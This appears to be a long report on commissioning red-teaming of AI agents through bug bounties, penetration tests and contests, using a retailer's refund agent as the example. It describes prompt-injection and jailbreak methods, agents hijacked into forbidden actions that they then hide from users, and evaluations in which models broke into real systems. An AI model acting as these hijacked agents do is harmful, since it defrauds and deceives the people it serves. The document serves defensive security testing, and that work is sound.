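Microsoft's bounties create a similar incentive. For a critical flaw, its Copilot programme pays up to $8,000 for what it calls inference manipulation, which is specific to AI, but up to $30,000 for code injection. A researcher equally good at both would need to find the AI flaw nearly four times as quickly to earn the same. Microsoft may be right that code injection does more damage, but with these bounties people will learn less from the programme about how the model behaves than its name suggests.

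The main advantage of a standing bounty is that it stays open when the model changes. A penetration test report describes the agent only as it was during the test, whereas bounty researchers can repeat their attacks as soon as a new version is released. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute hoped that bounties like those of OpenAI and Anthropic would help keep safeguards fit for purpose after deployment.

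A bounty can also reach people a security firm might not hire. At Generative Red Team 2, a policy researcher noticed that OLMo's documentation appeared to endorse legal advice. The retailer might learn from a former shop assistant who knows how customers cheat on returns, or from someone who tests the agent in Welsh.

But a bug bounty doesn't oblige anyone to test anything. If six months pass without a report on the agent's Welsh, the retailer won't know whether the agent is safe in Welsh or no Welsh speaker has tested it. A commissioner can offer a temporary bonus for a neglected area, but if it needs that area tested by a certain date, it will have to pay testers whether or not they find anything.

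### Anthropic's standing bounty

Anthropic has tried to direct researchers more closely by paying for a single kind of result. Its programme began with short rounds. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company yet had a formal process to pay independent researchers for safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to a set number of harmful questions. Invited researchers tested safeguards that the company had not yet released.

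Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum bounty to $25,000 for a round that ended on 18 May 2025 and again tested unreleased safeguards. Four days later, it moved the participants to a continuing programme. The rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, raised the maximum to $35,000, which appears to be the latest figure.

The maximum bounty has more than doubled, but its scope has narrowed. The first round covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, the 2025 round left out cyberattacks, and the current rules are about biological threats. The increase might mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that Anthropic is more worried about biology. We can't tell which from the published maximums, and they don't show what anyone was actually paid.

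Researchers apply through a form, and Anthropic reviews applications as they come in. Accepted researchers get an invitation through HackerOne, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a shared set of harmful biological questions. They can submit reports at any time. Anthropic grades the answers by how detailed and accurate they are and pays on a sliding scale, so a method that gets partial answers may still earn something. The published rules don't include criteria for deciding whether a method is new.

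Anthropic also gives researchers free access, for authorised testing only, to a model with the same safeguards as its latest and most advanced one. This removes a cost that would keep some people out and lets Anthropic distinguish testers from real attackers. The company also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects attacks, which it could not learn from a written report alone.

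Anthropic also gains from failed attempts, because it can study the skilled work of researchers who never earn a reward. Participants agree that it may indefinitely use, store, share and publish all the data they submit in connection with the programme, including what they enter into its products, for safety research and model development. This arrangement is good for Anthropic, and for the public if it leads to better safeguards. A researcher might reasonably ask for a small fixed fee in return.

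### Microsoft's terms and the question of secrecy

Microsoft's Copilot programme makes almost the opposite choices.

| | Anthropic's model safety bounty | Microsoft's Copilot bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | By application and invitation | Open to most people aged 14 or over, outside countries under sanctions |
| Target | Universal jailbreaks that reveal harmful biological information | Security flaws that affect customers |
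| Highest listed reward | $35,000 | $30,000, with more at Microsoft's discretion |
| Jailbreaks that affect only the attacker | Eligible if universal | Usually no reward |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's permission, even after a repair | General account after the repair, attack details 30 days later |
| Rights over submissions | Anthropic may use and publish all submitted data indefinitely | Researcher keeps ownership but grants Microsoft a permanent licence |

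Microsoft's bounty program is concerned with customers, so it doesn't usually pay for reports of harmful content, leaks of the assistant's hidden instructions, or cases in which the model only appears to run code. Researchers can still report harmful content through the same portal by marking it as harm from AI.

The two companies differ most over secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they take part. They need permission to describe any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has dealt with, or to reveal the questions, the safeguards or the names of other participants. Anthropic is less strict about ordinary software flaws. In its security bounty, it supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to wait for written confirmation and agree on the timing.

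There are good reasons to treat a jailbreak differently from a software flaw. A software repair usually closes the hole on every updated machine, but a jailbreak may still work on another company's model or on the next version of the same one, as Hall's counts suggest. A published method for extracting biological information could help someone dangerous long after Anthropic had blocked it. The question set needs protection too, because participants could otherwise share prompts that work only on those questions.

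Researchers lose a lot by staying silent, though. Many build careers on published work, and taking part in a confidential programme counts for much less on a CV than a paper. Other developers can't learn from a flaw they never hear about, and outsiders can't judge whether the company was right to reject a report. Anthropic, meanwhile, keeps the right to publish the same data.

Secrecy may also push some people out of the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so they lose a chance to do so whenever a researcher stays away. One researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed the claim, saying that some of the outputs had not come from the model and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Readers had little way to judge who was right. A trusted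 third party with access to the evidence could have settled the dispute without publishing the method.

Anthropic has a strong case for keeping working methods and the questions secret indefinitely when the subject is biological weapons, but a weaker one for banning any general account of a flaw it has repaired. A commissioner could let researchers publish the type of weakness, the date and the severity after a fixed period, but not the method. Our retailer has no such reason for secrecy. Microsoft's 30-day wait should be enough once the retailer has repaired its refund software.

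### Machine-written reports

All these terms are based on the assumption that a person found the flaw and understands the report. That assumption failed badly for curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, in 2025 and early 2026, when its small security team received a flood of AI-written reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried several ways to stop AI slop reports before ending the project's bug bounty. According to LWN, he made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reported that from February 2026, curl would take reports through GitHub and pay nothing for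 them.

The number of reports soon fell, but curl had stopped paying rewards and moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. curl (2026) admitted that it did not know which change had caused the drop. It also found GitHub unsuitable, partly because the team couldn't publish invalid reports or label them as AI-written. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports to curl were no longer a problem, but that the number of reports had risen along with their quality. A summary of his post, daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, says that volume had doubled again and that about 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities. Nearly all showed signs of AI assistance. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that it had changed nothing and the tools had improved.

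Ending the rewards may have driven away some people who were sending junk for money, but it did not keep the volume down, since the new wave of reports came when no money was on offer. Better tools had also changed the burden on the team reviewing them. When 15–16% of reports are valid, a team still reads more than five invalid reports for each valid one, and a plausible invalid report takes longer to reject than an obviously foolish one.

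In July 2026 the curl team stopped handling vulnerability reports, by any route, until 3 August (curl, 2026). curl's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes a month in which the maintainers rested and caught up on neglected work, although the team did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. The feared backlog did not arrive. Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly notes that seven reports came in during the first week, one of them a real flaw of low severity. A volunteer project can justify such a break more easily than a retailer whose agent issues refunds throughout the summer.

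Companies with paid staff have mostly kept their rewards and tightened their rules. Anthropic's security bounty requires a working demonstration and lets staff close false or theoretical AI-written reports as not applicable. Microsoft expects researchers to verify what their tools produce and may suspend anyone who sends many reports that no human has checked. Neither company bans AI, which is sensible because a ban would be hard to enforce and would exclude good work.

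Microsoft's results suggest that paying for reports is still worthwhile. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) reports that the company paid over $20 million to 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, compared with $17 million to 344 the year before. The article attributes the growth to a wider range of eligible targets and to AI-assisted reporting. Average earnings per paid researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000. These figures cover all of Microsoft's bounties, not just those for AI products.

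A false report can be harder to dismiss for an AI target than for curl, because a real flaw may not reproduce on every attempt. But unlike curl, the retailer's agent runs on the retailer's own systems, so the retailer can require a conversation ID with each report. A triager can then look up the exchange and close the report in a minute if it never took place. A machine could still hold ten thousand real conversations and report every odd reply, so the retailer will also need to limit how many reports a new account can send.

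## Penetration tests

In a bug bounty, the researchers choose what to attack. If the retailer wants its refund agent thoroughly tested before the Christmas rush, it can instead accept the consultancy's offer of three people for two weeks at a fixed fee. The team will work through an agreed list of tests and record every result, including when the agent behaves well. A bounty rarely produces these clean results, and they are a large part of what the retailer is paying for.

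OWASP's *AI security testing*, a free guide from a worldwide community of security specialists, divides the work into steps. The team agrees on the scope, studies the system, identifies threats, designs attack scenarios and runs them. It then assesses the risks, helps plan fixes and retests. Some of these steps have to happen before the two weeks begin.

### Threat model and access

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, how they could do it and what harm would follow. Microsoft's internal AI red team starts with possible harms and works backwards. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from known attacks.

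The retailer might worry most about refunds for goods nobody returned, replies that contain a stranger's address, and false promises about returns. The team then asks who could cause each one. A thief with a customer account could try the chat window, and someone without an account could send an email. NIST warns that agents face a growing risk of hijacking when they process outside material such as emails. An employee who can edit the retailer's help pages could also attack the agent if it reads those pages.

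The threat model should also include honest customers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to get it.

It makes sense for the retailer to give the testers the agent's hidden instructions, a list of its tools and permissions, its logs and a diagram of the systems around it. If they saw only what a customer sees, they would spend much of their two weeks working out how the agent is built, which a thief may have months to do. The team also needs a staff account and at least two customer accounts, so that it can check whether one customer can reach the other's orders. Few companies would publish all this for a bounty crowd, but the retailer can share it with three named people under a confidentiality agreement.

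OWASP recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, and with its filters switched on. The retailer can't follow this advice exactly, because it doesn't want the test to pay out real money. It can build a copy with invented customers, a dummy payment system and a mail server that delivers nothing externally. The final report should list these differences, because an attack that succeeds on the copy might fail against the live agent, for example if a fraud check runs only on real payments.

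### Rules for the testers and the agent

The rules of engagement set out when the team may test, whom to call if something breaks, how to store personal data and when to stop. They also mark the limits of the retailer's authority, which covers its own refund software but not the courier's tracking system or the model supplier's servers. The team needs the owners' permission to attack those systems, or it must attack stand-ins instead.

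For ordinary software, rules that bind the testers are usually enough. But the retailer's agent can send emails and move money by itself, and the testers are trying to make it disobey its instructions. If they succeed, it may also ignore an instruction to stay within scope, so the limits have to work even when the agent doesn't follow instructions.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let Claude models break into three real organisations' systems. The retailer and the consultancy should therefore each check that the agent's environment is isolated before the first attack, rather than assume the other has. They can do this by trying to reach an outside address from it and confirming that the attempt fails. The agent should be able to connect only to listed systems, and its passwords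 should work only on the copy.

The agent's instructions should also describe the scope accurately. If they wrongly describe the agent's whole environment as simulated, it may treat a real system as part of the exercise. Someone with the authority to switch the agent off should monitor the logs whenever tests are running, including overnight. The same limits should apply to any AI agent the consultancy uses to generate attacks.

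### What the team examines

OWASP divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, its tools, the infrastructure, and messages between agents. The retailer has only one agent, so the plan should record that the fourth layer doesn't apply.

The team first checks that each control works in normal use. For example, a tester might politely ask for a refund above the agent's limit. If the agent pays it, the retailer has a serious problem even without an attacker.

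The team tests the tools by bypassing the model and sending improper requests to the refund software. OWASP recommends this because a limit that exists only in the agent's prompt does not reliably protect against injected instructions.

The agent also searches order notes and help pages before it answers, and the team tests this retrieval step separately. The team runs the same search with two customers' credentials. If one customer's search returns the other's notes, the system fails the test even if the model doesn't use them, because the data has already reached somewhere it shouldn't be. The team also checks whether an old returns policy disappears from the search results after the retailer deletes it.

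To test for indirect prompt injection, the team hides an instruction in a document and checks whether the agent obeys it. The team should first load the document in the normal way and confirm that the agent retrieves it. Otherwise, a clean result may mean only that the agent never saw the instruction.

Identity checks are easy to overlook because they may seem to work. For example, an agent might accept a name and postcode as proof that a customer placed an order, but anyone who has picked up a discarded parcel label knows both. The team should check whether access depends on the user's login or on what the user types.

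Finally, the team tests what happens when the agent's output reaches other software. Employees may read the agent's notes in a web browser, and if the page displays them without sanitizing them, code in a note could run on an employee's computer. The retailer can fix this flaw in the page without changing the model. A testing kit from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, also combines tests of outputs with tests of components such as filters and retrieval. Component tests take longer to set up, but they show the retailer which part to repair.

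### Using OWASP's lists

The retailer's auditors will want a plan they can compare with a recognised standard. Many teams use the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks in software built on large language models. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, this edition has the same ten categories as the 2025 edition but reorders eight and renames one. A finding labelled only with a number could point to the wrong risk, so the plan should give each risk's name and the edition.

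For test procedures, the team can use OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (OWASP, 2025). Version 1, released in November 2025, contains 32 repeatable test cases for an AI system's application, model, infrastructure and data. The guide predates the 2026 Top 10, so the team has to match the two itself. The table shows one way to do this for the refund agent, using the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

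| Risk in the 2026 Top 10 | Scenario for the refund agent | Closest test cases, by name |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | An email contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | A customer asks for someone else's address | Sensitive data leak; input leakage |
| 3. Excessive agency | The agent can issue refunds above its intended limit | Agentic behaviour limits; plugin boundary violations |
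| 4. Supply chain | An outdated component opens customers' attachments | Supply chain tampering |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | False examples enter the data used to tune the agent | Poisoned training sets; fine-tuning poisoning |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | One customer's endless requests run up a huge bill | Resource exhaustion |
| 7. Misinformation | The agent invents a longer returns period | Hallucinations; over-reliance on AI |
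| 8. Hidden context exposure | The agent reveals its private instructions | Prompt disclosure |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search mixes up two customers' notes | Embedding manipulation |
| 10. Improper output handling | Code in the agent's note runs in an employee's browser | Unsafe outputs |

If the retailer buys its model from a lab, the team can't inspect the lab's training data. It can check any data the retailer added, but it should mark the rest as untested. OWASP treats such gaps as findings, which keeps readers from mistaking an untested item for one that passed.

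The Top 10 also lacks separate categories for toxic output and biased content, although the testing guide has test cases for both. A team that used only the Top 10 might never check whether the agent insults customers. Real Python notes that OWASP released a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025, which covers risks such as goal hijacking. The retailer's agent acts on its own, so the plan should draw on that list as well. Neither list replaces an ordinary test of the website and the refund software.

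The ranking may not suit the retailer either. OWASP (2026) says in its September announcement that it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents, which makes the list a better guide to what goes wrong across many organisations. The retailer still has to weigh its own risks. Improper output handling is last in the Top 10, but it could be among the most serious for a company whose staff read the agent's notes all day.

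### A coverage example

Suppose the team writes eight scenarios for each of the ten risks and runs each scenario 20 times. That makes 10 × 8 × 20 = 1,600 trials.

The repetitions are necessary because the agent's output is partly random. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute found that the average success rate of hijacking attacks rose from 57% to 80% when it repeated the attacks. The team should therefore record how many of the 20 tries succeeded.

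Each trial might take five minutes by hand, because a tester has to create an order, send a message, read the reply, check whether any money moved and reset the account. At that rate, the full set would take about 133 hours. Three people working seven hours a day for ten days have 210 hours in total, but they also have to design the scenarios and write the report. A script that runs one trial a minute would finish in about 27 hours, much of it overnight.

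The script also has to recognise when an attack has succeeded, and OWASP suggests pairing each attack with a way to detect this. For refunds, the script can compare the dummy payments with the warehouse's records of returned goods. For leaks, the team can give one invented customer a unique address and search for it in replies to other customers.

Insults and false promises are harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. The testers should read every reply that the script flags and a sample of those it doesn't, because a detector that misses failures will make the agent look safe.

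Human testers should also do the work that depends on reacting to the agent. OWASP warns that a model that resists an attack in a single message may still fail over a long conversation. A script can send a prepared series of messages, but a good tester may notice a slight change in the agent's replies and follow it up.

Splitting the trials equally between scenarios is convenient but wasteful. Perhaps 20 of the 80 scenarios test ordinary software, such as whether the refund service rejects an amount above the limit. That software should give the same answer every time, so one trial of each is enough. This frees 380 trials. If the team moves them to the ten most costly scenarios, each of those gets 58 trials instead of 20, and the chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time rises from 64% to about 95%.

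However the team divides the 1,600 trials, they test only 80 ideas for attacking the agent. The team can measure how often those ideas work by running more repetitions, but it won't find new ones that way.

### Whether checklists find what matters

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail. One case supports the use of checklists. A video-processing service that used generative AI contained an outdated component, which an attacker could have exploited with a malicious video file to reach the service's internal resources. A routine check of component versions could have caught this familiar kind of software flaw, but a team that spent all its time on clever prompts might have missed it.

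In another case, Microsoft's testers found that a model usually refused to help with illegal activities when they asked in text, but often complied when they put the request in an image. Testers whose plan had a single entry for jailbreaks, and who tried only text, would have missed this weakness. The retailer's plan should therefore list every way input can reach the agent, including photographs of damaged goods if customers can send them.

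Combinations of weaknesses are a bigger problem. In one operation, the team used several weaknesses in turn to extract private user data. Testers with a checklist that included each weakness could still have missed the combined damage, particularly if they rated each one as minor and moved on.

Microsoft also tested an image generator for gender bias, a problem that can arise without an attacker. Testers wrote prompts about people such as secretaries and bosses without stating their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. They needed the repetition because a single picture of a male boss wouldn't show bias. Someone first had to think of the question, because a list of security risks wouldn't have suggested it.

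Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which runs models through a fixed set of tests. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they measure harms that people have already defined. A fixed set can also be misleading. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often when testers developed new ones for it. A pentest plan should therefore specify the outcomes to test and leave the testers free to change their methods.

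We can't learn from Microsoft's account how often checklists miss something important, because its own staff chose the cases and they don't compare a team using a checklist with one exploring the same product freely. The cases do show that each approach can catch things the other would miss. The retailer could keep the checklist as a minimum and reserve two of each tester's ten days for open exploration, starting from the harms it fears most.

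That exploration will depend heavily on the testers. A team of three may lack an important skill. OWASP recommends expertise in both AI and conventional attacks, plus experience with search systems if the agent retrieves documents. The retailer should ask for the names and experience of the people who will do the work, not just those who attend the sales meeting.

A weak team can also fill in all 80 rows of the results, and its clean results will look the same as a good team's. The retailer can check the team's skill by planting a few known weaknesses in the test copy and seeing whether the team finds them. It would have to remove the planted weaknesses afterwards.

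### The report and the retest

An auditor needs details of each prompt injection test, not just a statement that the agent passed. The entry for the hidden email instruction, for example, should give the date, the model version, the agent's prompt and permissions, the number of tries and the number of improper refunds. If the attack worked, it should also give the steps to reproduce it. Arora notes that pentesters support their findings with working examples, which reduces false alarms. The report should cover failed attacks in the same detail, although 20 failures don't prove that the next attack will fail.

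A general security certificate may not cover an AI agent's particular weaknesses. In *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a University of Washington thesis, Jannawar argues that SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards, don't cover flaws such as prompt injection. A retailer with both certificates could still have an agent that customers can trick into giving refunds by wording their requests a certain way.

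OWASP recommends ranking an agent's flaws partly by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions and whether anyone can reverse the harm. For a retailer's agent, issuing an improper refund would rank above giving a wrong delivery date, because the retailer can correct the date with another email but may never recover the money.

The retailer should arrange the retest before it signs the contract, while the consultancy can still reserve the testers' time. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, because a repair can introduce new problems. The team should also check that the agent still handles ordinary requests.

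Even a good report can go out of date without anyone realising. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, a project that turns known failures into automatic tests, warns that small changes to an agent's prompts, permissions or retrieval sources can bring old failures back. If someone at the retailer added a line to the prompt asking the agent to be more generous to unhappy customers, the report in the auditor's files would no longer describe the agent in use.

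Bozdemir claims that one-off pentests often fall short for agents that use tools. That view suits HackerOne's business, but it is worth taking seriously because a pentest's results can become outdated without anyone noticing. The retailer can reduce this risk by staying on one model version, where its supplier allows this, and by listing the changes that require new tests. It should also insist that the consultancy hand over its scripts. Staff can then rerun the 1,600 trials after each change, which takes a little over a day, and the retailer need only pay for human testers again when the agent gains a new tool or moves to a new model.

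## Time-bound challenges

A pentest of the refund agent depends on the ideas of three people. The retailer could instead put a copy of the agent online for a few weeks, invite several hundred people to attack it and offer prizes for success. This would concentrate effort before Christmas and let the retailer compare results between testers. But contestants do what earns prizes, so the retailer has to choose the rules carefully.

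Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) organised a well-documented challenge that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked simulated agents built on 22 language models. The rules are in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, and Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyse the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

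### Objectives and targets

If the retailer asked testers to get a refund for an order nobody had returned, payment records would show whether they had succeeded, whereas it would have to argue over every entry if it only asked them to make the agent misbehave. Zou and colleagues wrote 44 objectives with detailed criteria for success. Participants had to make an agent leak private data, adopt a harmful goal, produce forbidden content or take a forbidden action. Gray Swan also offered prizes to people who found an agent refusing a harmless request. The retailer should do the same, since an agent that refused every refund would otherwise look safe.

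The commissioner also has to decide whether to freeze the target. If the retailer repairs the agent on the third day, people who arrive on the fourth face a harder task for the same prize, and the retailer can't combine results from before and after the repair. Gray Swan released new objectives in four weekly waves, so latecomers had something new to attempt. It also added two models towards the end, including OpenAI's o3, which received 13,958 attempts, compared with 118,905 for the most tested model (Gray Swan, 2025). Zou and colleagues warn that o3's late arrival may have inflated its failure rate, presumably because participants had already spent weeks learning what worked on the other models.

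A contest can test a model alone or a whole product. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest whose organisers asked suppliers to switch off any filters around their models. This made the models easier to compare, but the results don't show how well a filtered product would withstand attacks. In the contest described in Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024), the target had several defences, including a classifier that detects injected instructions. The retailer should leave its own filters on, as in a pentest.

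### Entry and length

The agent challenge was open to anyone, as was Anthropic's public demo of a safety filter in February 2025. Like open bounties, open contests can attract unexpected talent. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. Gray Swan's first contest, in autumn 2024, offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 631 participants, while a later contest on indirect prompt injection offered the same sum and attracted 464. The drop gives his claim some support, but the tasks were different, so it may not mean that the pool of attackers has shrunk.

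Invitation-only entry makes more sense when the target is secret or the material is dangerous. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes using models without their usual safeguards, and the vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. An organiser can also limit entry without vetting anyone. For a five-day contest at a hacking conference, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* promised attendees stickers with an unlisted link.

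Contests vary greatly in length. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators, consists of three or four 25-minute sessions. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) lasted six weeks and required conventional hacking skills as well as skill with AI.

The evidence on when to end a challenge is mixed. *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, by Rice, Sherrets and Prins, describes an invited challenge in which 18 testers produced 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and over 100 in two weeks. If the total was close to 100, the pace fell from 26 on the first day to about six a day afterwards. Dziemian and colleagues saw no such slowdown in their contest, where successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts until the end.

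These results may be compatible. HackerOne was probably counting distinct findings, which become harder to find, whereas the contest counted an attack again when it worked on another model or scenario. A retailer looking for new flaws could therefore announce a two-week contest with the option to extend it if participants are still finding new flaws. It shouldn't base that decision on the number of successes, which can keep growing after participants run out of new ideas.

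### Grading

Gray Swan used AI judges to assess the 1.8 million attempts in the agent challenge. A person spending 30 seconds on each attempt would have needed 15,000 hours. Participants learned immediately whether an attack had worked and could appeal to human experts if they disagreed with the result.

Appeals correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because nobody appeals against a success they didn't deserve. Immediate verdicts also let participants adjust their wording until the judge accepts it, even if the agent hasn't failed. Zou and colleagues ran a stricter automated judge over the successful attacks before reusing them, which suggests they didn't fully trust the original verdicts.

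Dziemian and colleagues used ordinary software to check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. A language model then scored the agent's reply to the user from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, one of which was always that the reply concealed what had happened. An attack had to score above 7 on each criterion. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the software and two used only the language model. The researchers chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

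Participants submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, and the graders accepted 8,648. If the graders wrongly accepted even 1% of the failed attacks, about 600 of the recorded successes, or 7%, would be false.

The retailer can avoid most of these errors for refunds because its dummy payment system records every payment, but it will need people to judge insults. GSMA has three judges review each entry and requires two to approve it. If each judge is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time.

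### Prizes

Suppose the retailer offers $10,000 to the first person who gets an improper refund. If 50 equally good testers enter, each has an expected prize of $200. They will submit the first attack that works without checking how often it works, and most will stop once somebody has won. The retailer might learn about one flaw on the first afternoon and nothing more for the rest of the fortnight.

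Paying per success keeps people working but encourages them to mass-produce similar attacks, as the $50 rewards at Generative Red Team 2 did. A prize for speed favours people who are free when the contest opens and start with the easy objectives. A prize for novelty encourages people to look for unreported failures, but someone has to decide what counts as new.

Gray Swan used all four incentives in the agent challenge. It counted a "break" when a participant achieved an objective against a particular model, and gave no extra points for repeating the same break. It divided the $171,800 prize pool as follows:

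| Prize | Pool | How to win | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most breaks | $86,000 | Rank highly by number of breaks, with speed deciding ties | Attacking every model on every objective |
| Share per break | $45,000 | Receive an equal share for each break, up to the first 15,000 | Producing many breaks early |
| First to complete a model | $25,800 | Be first to achieve all of a wave's objectives on one model ($300 each) | Concentrating on one model and working fast |
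| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Be among the 20 people who report the most distinct refusals of harmless requests ($500 each) | Looking for variety |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | Be among the first 50 new participants to achieve a break ($100 each) | Trying red teaming for the first time |

About three quarters of the prize money depended on the number of breaks. A participant could score again by sending the same text to another model. None of the prizes for attacks required a new method, and only the over-refusals had to differ from one another.

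The top five participants all finished with 924 breaks and were ranked by speed alone. They had probably run out of things to break. There were 968 combinations of model and objective, but two models were added late, so some combinations may never have been available. The participant in fourth place won more money than anyone else in the top ten, $9,262 compared with the leader's $7,332, because the other prizes paid more than the final ranking.

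Testers also often reused attacks. Zou and colleagues found a template that worked on 58% of the objectives for one of Google's models when only the harmful request was changed. The retailer would want to know about such an attack, but it wouldn't want to pay for it 40 times. It could pay testers a modest sum for each objective they achieve, then have its own staff award a larger prize after the contest for the most useful new method.

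### Use of the data

People should know before they enter who will receive their attacks. The developers that sponsored the agent challenge received all the attacks. Gray Swan assured participants that it did not train its defences on their attacks, but this assurance did not cover using them to build tools for attacking models. Reflection, an AI developer that hired Gray Swan, states in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Gray Swan's automated attacker was trained partly on techniques from its contest platform. Many participants might not mind, but a commissioner should disclose such uses in its rules.

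Dziemian and colleagues released their data more selectively. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, while AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received everything. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on an open model from Alibaba but not on any closed model. Other researchers can therefore run the same scenarios without a ready-made set of attacks on commercial products. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that the centre will use the data to improve its own security tests and to advise on the design of future contests.

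### Results of the agent challenge

Participants in the agent challenge succeeded more than 62,000 times in about 1.8 million attempts, and each model failed repeatedly on every objective it faced. Success rates ranged from 1.47% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in extended reasoning mode to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Participants didn't know which models they were attacking and risked disqualification if they tried to find out.

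Dividing successes by attempts gives an overall success rate of about 3.5%, but Zou and colleagues report 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, which can presumably include several attempts. By their measure, direct attacks in the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect prompt injections 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. This should worry the retailer, because its agent reads emails from strangers and can issue refunds. The researchers found little relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so buying a more powerful model may not solve the problem.

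Zou and colleagues also turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attempt per objective, the models failed on between 20% and 60% of the objectives. With ten attempts, most failed on nearly all of them. These rates are much higher than those in the contest because every attack in the benchmark had already worked at least once. They planned to keep the benchmark private so that developers couldn't prepare their models for it.

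Gray Swan paid 161 people, about 8% of those who took part. The ten highest-ranked participants together won about $53,700, nearly a third of the prize pool, and the company offered them fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. Some of the unpaid participants no doubt enjoyed themselves or learned something, but a retailer that needs the same people again next year may not be able to count on that to bring them back.

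### The indirect prompt injection contest

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. A successful injection had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of this in its reply to the user. For the retailer, this would be an email that makes the agent mark an urgent complaint as resolved and leave it out of the morning summary.

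The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers succeeded against Opus in 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. Newer models have since replaced both, so the ranking is now less useful than the method.

Anthropic proposed the contest and its models did best, but the differences between models are unlikely to come from testers favouring or avoiding a particular company. The organisers gave the models different false names for each participant and randomised which one appeared first, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 testers. The exact percentages are less reliable, because a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes.

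The organisers built a reusable benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran it on all 13 models and two others. The results showed some progress between generations. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

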